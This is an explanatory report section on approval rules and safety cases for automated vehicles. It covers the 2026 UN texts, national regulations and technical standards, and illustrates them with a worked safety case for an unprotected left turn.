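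## What do approval rules and safety cases ask for?

New international rules rely more on a safety case, the manufacturer's argument that its vehicle is safe, than on pass-fail tests. Uncertainty estimates can be evidence in a safety case, but the manufacturer has to show how errors in them affect crash risk. For the left turn, showing this requires assumptions about other drivers that are hard to test before release.

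### Two UN texts

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for two closely matching texts. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose members mostly approve vehicle types before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty whose members include the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

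A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the members of the 1958 treaty six months to object to No. 185, which takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported a shorter wait, saying the rules should enter into force within about a month. The GTR does not automatically become national law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member of the 1998 treaty should start a process to adopt all or part of it, and a member that decides it cannot must explain why in writing.

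A guidance document will help manufacturers and authorities interpret both texts without adding obligations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists it for possible adoption in March 2027. Authorities may therefore have only a draft of the guidance when they apply No. 185 in its first weeks.

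### What a manufacturer must show

Both texts require a *safety management system*, which is the manufacturer's procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the life of the driving system. Auditors check these procedures. The manufacturer must also show that its test environments are credible, including any simulator whose results it relies on. After release, it must monitor how the vehicles perform and report serious incidents. Every vehicle must carry a recorder for safety data.

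The *safety case* organizes this material into claims, arguments and evidence. The claims apply within the *operational design domain*, the conditions the manufacturer designed the system for, such as certain streets, speeds and weather. An independent reviewer must examine the case. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US trade group for carmakers and suppliers, complained to NHTSA that the January 2026 draft of the GTR did not specify whether this reviewer must come from outside the company.

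That draft includes one absolute requirement, that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions". The Alliance objects that no driver or machine can promise this, given hidden road users, stopping distances and unpredictable people. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a proposal for the guidance makes the requirement more workable. If the vehicle has a collision during approval testing, the manufacturer must find the root cause and, if the driving system contributed, show how it has dealt with the problem in the final version.

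Finding the root cause may be difficult when a single network does all the driving. Japan raised this problem in October 2026 and proposed that the drafting group consider specific requirements for end-to-end systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The Netherlands prefers to regulate how a company manages its data, training and model changes, partly to avoid a new approval after each model update. However, an update can change the failure rate even if the company followed every procedure. The drafting group has until January 2029 to propose amendments.

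### Which human driver?

The general standard requires the system to be free of unreasonable risk and to drive "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". This is stricter than matching the average driver in crash statistics. Suppose drunk, distracted and speeding drivers cover 5% of all miles but cause a third of injury crashes. Everyone else then causes injury crashes at 0.67/0.95, or about 70%, of the average rate per mile. A fleet that matched the average would have about 40% more injury crashes per mile than these more careful drivers.

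In a December 2024 survey by Consumer Reports (2026), 68% of US adults said that safety standards for automated vehicles should be stricter than those for ordinary cars.

It is hard to measure how a competent and careful driver would do. Under a proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the manufacturer chooses and explains a method. It could compare the vehicle with a model of a reference driver, check the vehicle's behaviour directly, or do both. Authorities should not presume that one method is better than another.

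These methods can give different results at the left turn. A model driver with quick reactions might avoid a collision after turning into a gap that a careful person would not have taken. The comparison would then show that the ego vehicle brakes as well as the model driver, but not that it chose its gap carefully. An assessor would need to know what the model driver does before the conflict begins.

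### Numbers and the behaviour of others

An amendment to the draft UN GTR in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) specifies a deceleration threshold of 4 metres per second squared and an image-recording interval from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. Neither is a limit on how often a vehicle may crash. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the draft does not prescribe a single performance metric with a clear cut-off.

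Several proposals for the guidance would affect how a manufacturer tests forecasts. Under one proposal, tests that involve other road users should include a sufficiently broad range of real behaviours from the operational design domain. A test at the junction in which every oncoming driver kept a steady speed would not include a broad enough range. The proposal also encourages manufacturers to show how they calculated the number of participants.

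A proposal about testing the vehicle's fallback is less strict. The manufacturer would have to justify the number of scenarios, but the drafters removed an earlier reference to statistical methods for choosing that number. A manufacturer could then justify a small set of tests by their variety, although variety alone is little help in estimating how often the fallback fails.

The rules forbid unreasonable disruption of traffic. Another proposal, from the UK, would clarify that waiting at an unprotected turn, like the one in the running example, is normal interaction. A vehicle whose policy is uncertain could then wait for a larger gap without breaking this rule, though the clarification presumably would not excuse a vehicle that blocks the street indefinitely.

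### National rules

The EU's own approval rule (European Commission, 2022) combines performance requirements and tests with an assessment of the manufacturer's safety documents. It also suggested a benchmark of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, while allowing manufacturers to justify a different measure. For a fleet that averages 20 mph, this equals 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, about half the current US rate. Demonstrating the benchmark rate from driving alone would take 30 million hours, or 600 million miles, without a death. A later Commission amendment extends the rule to more kinds of vehicle and brings its definitions closer to the UN framework.

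China's mandatory national standard is due to apply from July 2027. In January 2026, China's representative told the UN working party that the standard builds on the draft GTR but has additional and more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case that satisfies the GTR may therefore not be enough in China.

In the US, the manufacturer certifies that a vehicle meets federal standards, and NHTSA mostly intervenes after release, through investigations and recalls. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. The update may include chapters on safety cases, testing methods and remote assistance, and the public can comment until 31 July 2027. NHTSA has also asked to renew mandatory crash reporting, in *NHTSA's Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems (2026)*, and has issued interim guidance on exemptions for commercial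 deployment, in *NHTSA's AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance (2026)*.

The UK passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024 but still needs secondary legislation to implement it. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN text to shape the technical requirements for approval. The Act adds British rules on authorisation, operator licences and the monitoring of vehicles in use.

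### What technical standards add

Several voluntary standards help a developer decide what belongs in a safety case. Traditional safety engineering focuses on faults, such as a sensor that stops working. *ISO 21448* deals with hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. The Cruise crash of June 2022, in which the software wrongly predicted that an oncoming car would turn right, resulted from a hazard of this kind. The standard distinguishes known from unknown scenarios and hazardous from harmless ones. Developers redesign the system to handle known hazards and search for unknown ones through testing and driving.

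*ISO/PAS 8800* extends this to components that learn from data. Developers specify what the training and test data must contain, look for weaknesses in the trained model, and argue that the remaining weaknesses are acceptable. For the left turn, they might require recordings of oncoming drivers who speed up, because a predictor trained without them may assign that behavior a negligible probability.

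*UL 4600* lists the subjects that a safety case for a driverless vehicle must address but sets no pass marks for its driving. It also calls for *safety performance indicators*, measurements used to test particular claims while the vehicle is in use. If a safety case includes the claim that the vehicle turns in front of a non-yielding driver once in 2,000 turns, but the fleet does so once in 500, the claim is false even if nobody has crashed.

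*IEEE 2846* concerns what a safety model should assume about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of others, such as how hard an oncoming driver might accelerate. It identifies the assumptions a developer needs to make but does not fix their values. The values chosen can determine whether the ego vehicle turns. Suppose an oncoming car is travelling at 13 metres per second, 60 metres from the point where the paths cross, and the ego vehicle needs 3.5 seconds to clear that point. The car would take about 4.6 seconds to arrive at constant speed, which leaves enough time to turn. If the safety model assumes the car might accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, the arrival time falls to about 3.3 seconds and the ego vehicle has to wait.

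| Assumed acceleration of the oncoming car | Time until it arrives | Does the ego vehicle clear the point first? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 s | Yes |
| 2 m/s² | 3.6 s | Yes, by 0.1 s |
| 4 m/s² | 3.1 s | No |

Assuming a higher limit on other drivers' acceleration protects against more of them but makes the ego vehicle wait more often. A calibrated forecast can help the developer choose a limit by estimating how many drivers exceed each one. The safety case then has to account for the drivers who exceed the chosen limit.

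BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems* is a broader guidance document that covers design, testing and monitoring after release. It exempts systems that were already in use or under development when it appeared, so a robotaxi company could be outside its scope for years.

### A safety case for the left turn

The top claim is that, within the operational design domain, the unprotected left turn carries no unreasonable risk. Suppose the manufacturer defines this as at most one injury crash with an oncoming vehicle in 5 million turns. (All the figures in this example are invented.) It estimates the rate as

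$$R = c \times f \times s$$

Here a conflict is a turn in which the ego vehicle goes even though the oncoming driver does not yield. The share of turns that are conflicts is c, the share of conflicts that end in a collision is f, and the share of those collisions that injure someone is s. If c is 1 in 2,000, f is 1 in 1,000 and s is 1 in 4, the rate is one injury crash in 8 million turns, which meets the limit.

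| Supporting claim | Evidence an assessor would want | Objection that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecasts:** conflicts occur in at most 1 in 2,000 turns | Forecasts and outcomes logged with the version due for release, including separate results for fast drivers and poor visibility | The drivers in the log were reacting to an earlier, more cautious version |
| **Response to doubt:** at most 1 in 1,000 conflicts ends in a collision | Staged conflicts, with the time between each warning and the last moment at which the car could stop safely | The predictor and the monitor have the same blind spot, so no warning comes |
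| **Monitoring after release:** the company detects a doubling of the conflict rate and restricts the turn in time | Limits set before release, counts of turns as well as conflicts, and a named person who can suspend the turn | The vehicle logs only the conflicts that it recognises |

The first claim is fairly easy to test. By the rule used earlier for deaths, if 6,000 independent turns produce no conflicts, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 2,000. If five conflicts occur, it needs about 21,000 turns to reach the same conclusion. Either test is feasible for a fleet, but the turns must come from the planner the manufacturer intends to release, because other drivers react to how it drives. A conformal guarantee has the same limitation, since it also assumes that new turns resemble the old ones.

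The second claim needs far more evidence. Showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 conflicts end in a collision takes 3,000 conflicts without a collision. At one conflict per 2,000 turns, that is 6 million turns on public roads. Regulators are unlikely to let a manufacturer test whether the car can stop this way, so the manufacturer will have to stage most of the conflicts on a track or in simulation.

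The result depends on which drivers the manufacturer includes in the staged conflicts. Suppose it includes no speeding drivers, but they cause a tenth of real conflicts, and 1 in 50 of those conflicts ends in a collision. The true value of f is then 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0029, and the rate rises to one injury crash in 2.8 million turns, well above the limit. An assessor could find this weakness without access to the neural network, by asking how often oncoming drivers speed and comparing that with the test plan.

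Combining the estimates also lowers confidence in the result. If the manufacturer has 95% confidence in each of its limits for c and f, it can claim only 90% confidence that both hold. It also needs evidence for s, because crashes during a turn across fast traffic may be more severe than the average junction crash.

The vehicle's response to uncertainty must include a place to stop. The UN texts require the vehicle to be able to reach a *mitigated risk condition* when it cannot continue. Canada has suggested adding examples of where it might stop, such as in its lane, on the shoulder or in a parking spot. Stopping halfway across the oncoming lane can be worse than completing the turn, so the safety case should identify the last point where the car can still stop outside the path of oncoming traffic and show that warnings come before the car reaches that point.

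The vehicle should not depend on a remote operator to solve a problem in time. The UK has suggested that the drafting group consider new requirements for what the vehicle does when expected remote support does not arrive. An assessor could test this by cutting the connection as the vehicle approaches a junction.

For the third claim, conflicts are much more useful than crashes because they are more frequent. The expected number of conflicts in 20,000 turns is 10 at the assumed rate and 20 if the rate doubled. A company that investigates when it counts at least 16 conflicts would detect the doubling 84% of the time and raise a false alarm about 5% of the time if the rate had not changed. Detecting a doubling of injury crashes equally well would take 80 million turns.

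This works only if the count of conflicts predicts crashes. In October 2026, the European Commission presented the UN drafting group with a test of two possible indicators on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and time to collision with 0.832. These are good results, but following distance has little to do with a car that crosses the ego vehicle's path. A manufacturer would need to test an indicator designed for left turns, such as the time between one car leaving the crossing point and the other reaching it.

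Under TRL's *Safety Monitoring Framework*, a British research proposal, the operator would collect data on unsafe events and set out its monitoring duties in a deployment safety case. Events that the vehicle misses still require an outside check. If the car never detects a pedestrian behind the parked van, its log may show an uneventful turn. Reviewing roadside camera footage of a random sample of turns could reveal some of these cases.

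A complete safety case would contain further branches for the pedestrian, vehicles behind the ego vehicle and hardware faults. The manufacturer could not treat all the branches as independent because, for example, glare can both hide the pedestrian from the ego vehicle and delay an oncoming driver's reaction.

### Flexible cases or fixed tests?

A fixed test has a result that everyone can check. UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule for automated lane keeping, has one for a slower vehicle that cuts in ahead. If the manoeuvre was visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the automated vehicle must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision at the moment the other vehicle enters the lane exceeds

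$$\frac{v}{2 \times 6} + 0.35 \text{ seconds}$$

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. With a difference of 10 metres per second, the threshold is 1.18 seconds. The manufacturer does not get to choose the threshold or explain away a failure.

A similar test for the left turn could check whether the ego vehicle brakes when an oncoming car speeds up at a specified distance. It would provide much less evidence about risk in ordinary traffic. Even 100 staged turns without a failure show only that the failure rate under those test conditions is below about 3%. Developers could also train a policy to do well on a published list of scenarios without improving it elsewhere.

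Safety cases can adapt to different designs and streets, and to hazards that a test's designers did not foresee. In its comments, the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) supported the draft GTR's preference for performance-based over prescriptive requirements. But this flexibility gives the manufacturer much influence over the standard it has to meet. In the left-turn example, the manufacturer chose the acceptable crash rate, the staged conflicts and the model of other drivers.

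Consumer Reports wants objective criteria and independent assessment, and warns that safety cases could otherwise become "unreviewed self-attestations". It also wants companies to report miles driven along with crashes, and to disclose whether a remote operator was involved. These demands address real gaps, but total mileage would still not show how many left turns a fleet made.

The Alliance agrees that the comparison with a careful driver lacks objective measures, and that the draft GTR does not explain how many scenarios are enough. But it opposes mandatory review before release. It argues that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as thoroughly as the draft requires, and that NHTSA lacks the legal authority to approve vehicles beforehand. A shortage of qualified reviewers is a serious practical problem, but it also gives reason to doubt that a manufacturer's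 own reviewers would find every mistake.

The Alliance also wants legal protection for companies' internal safety analyses, because it fears that opponents in court could use them against the companies. A manufacturer without this protection has a reason to leave doubts about its forecasts out of the safety case, but too much protection could keep people injured in a crash from getting evidence that the company knew about the danger.

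Fixed tests are best for abilities that engineers can measure repeatedly, such as braking for a visible pedestrian. A safety case is better for estimating how often rare combinations of events will occur in a particular city. Regulators can require both, as the EU does. The UN texts also allow *confirmatory tests*, for which the assessor can choose scenarios by looking for weak points in the manufacturer's claims. In the left-turn example, the assessor could add the speeding drivers that the manufacturer left out. Under the draft GTR, however, each country decides whether to run these tests.
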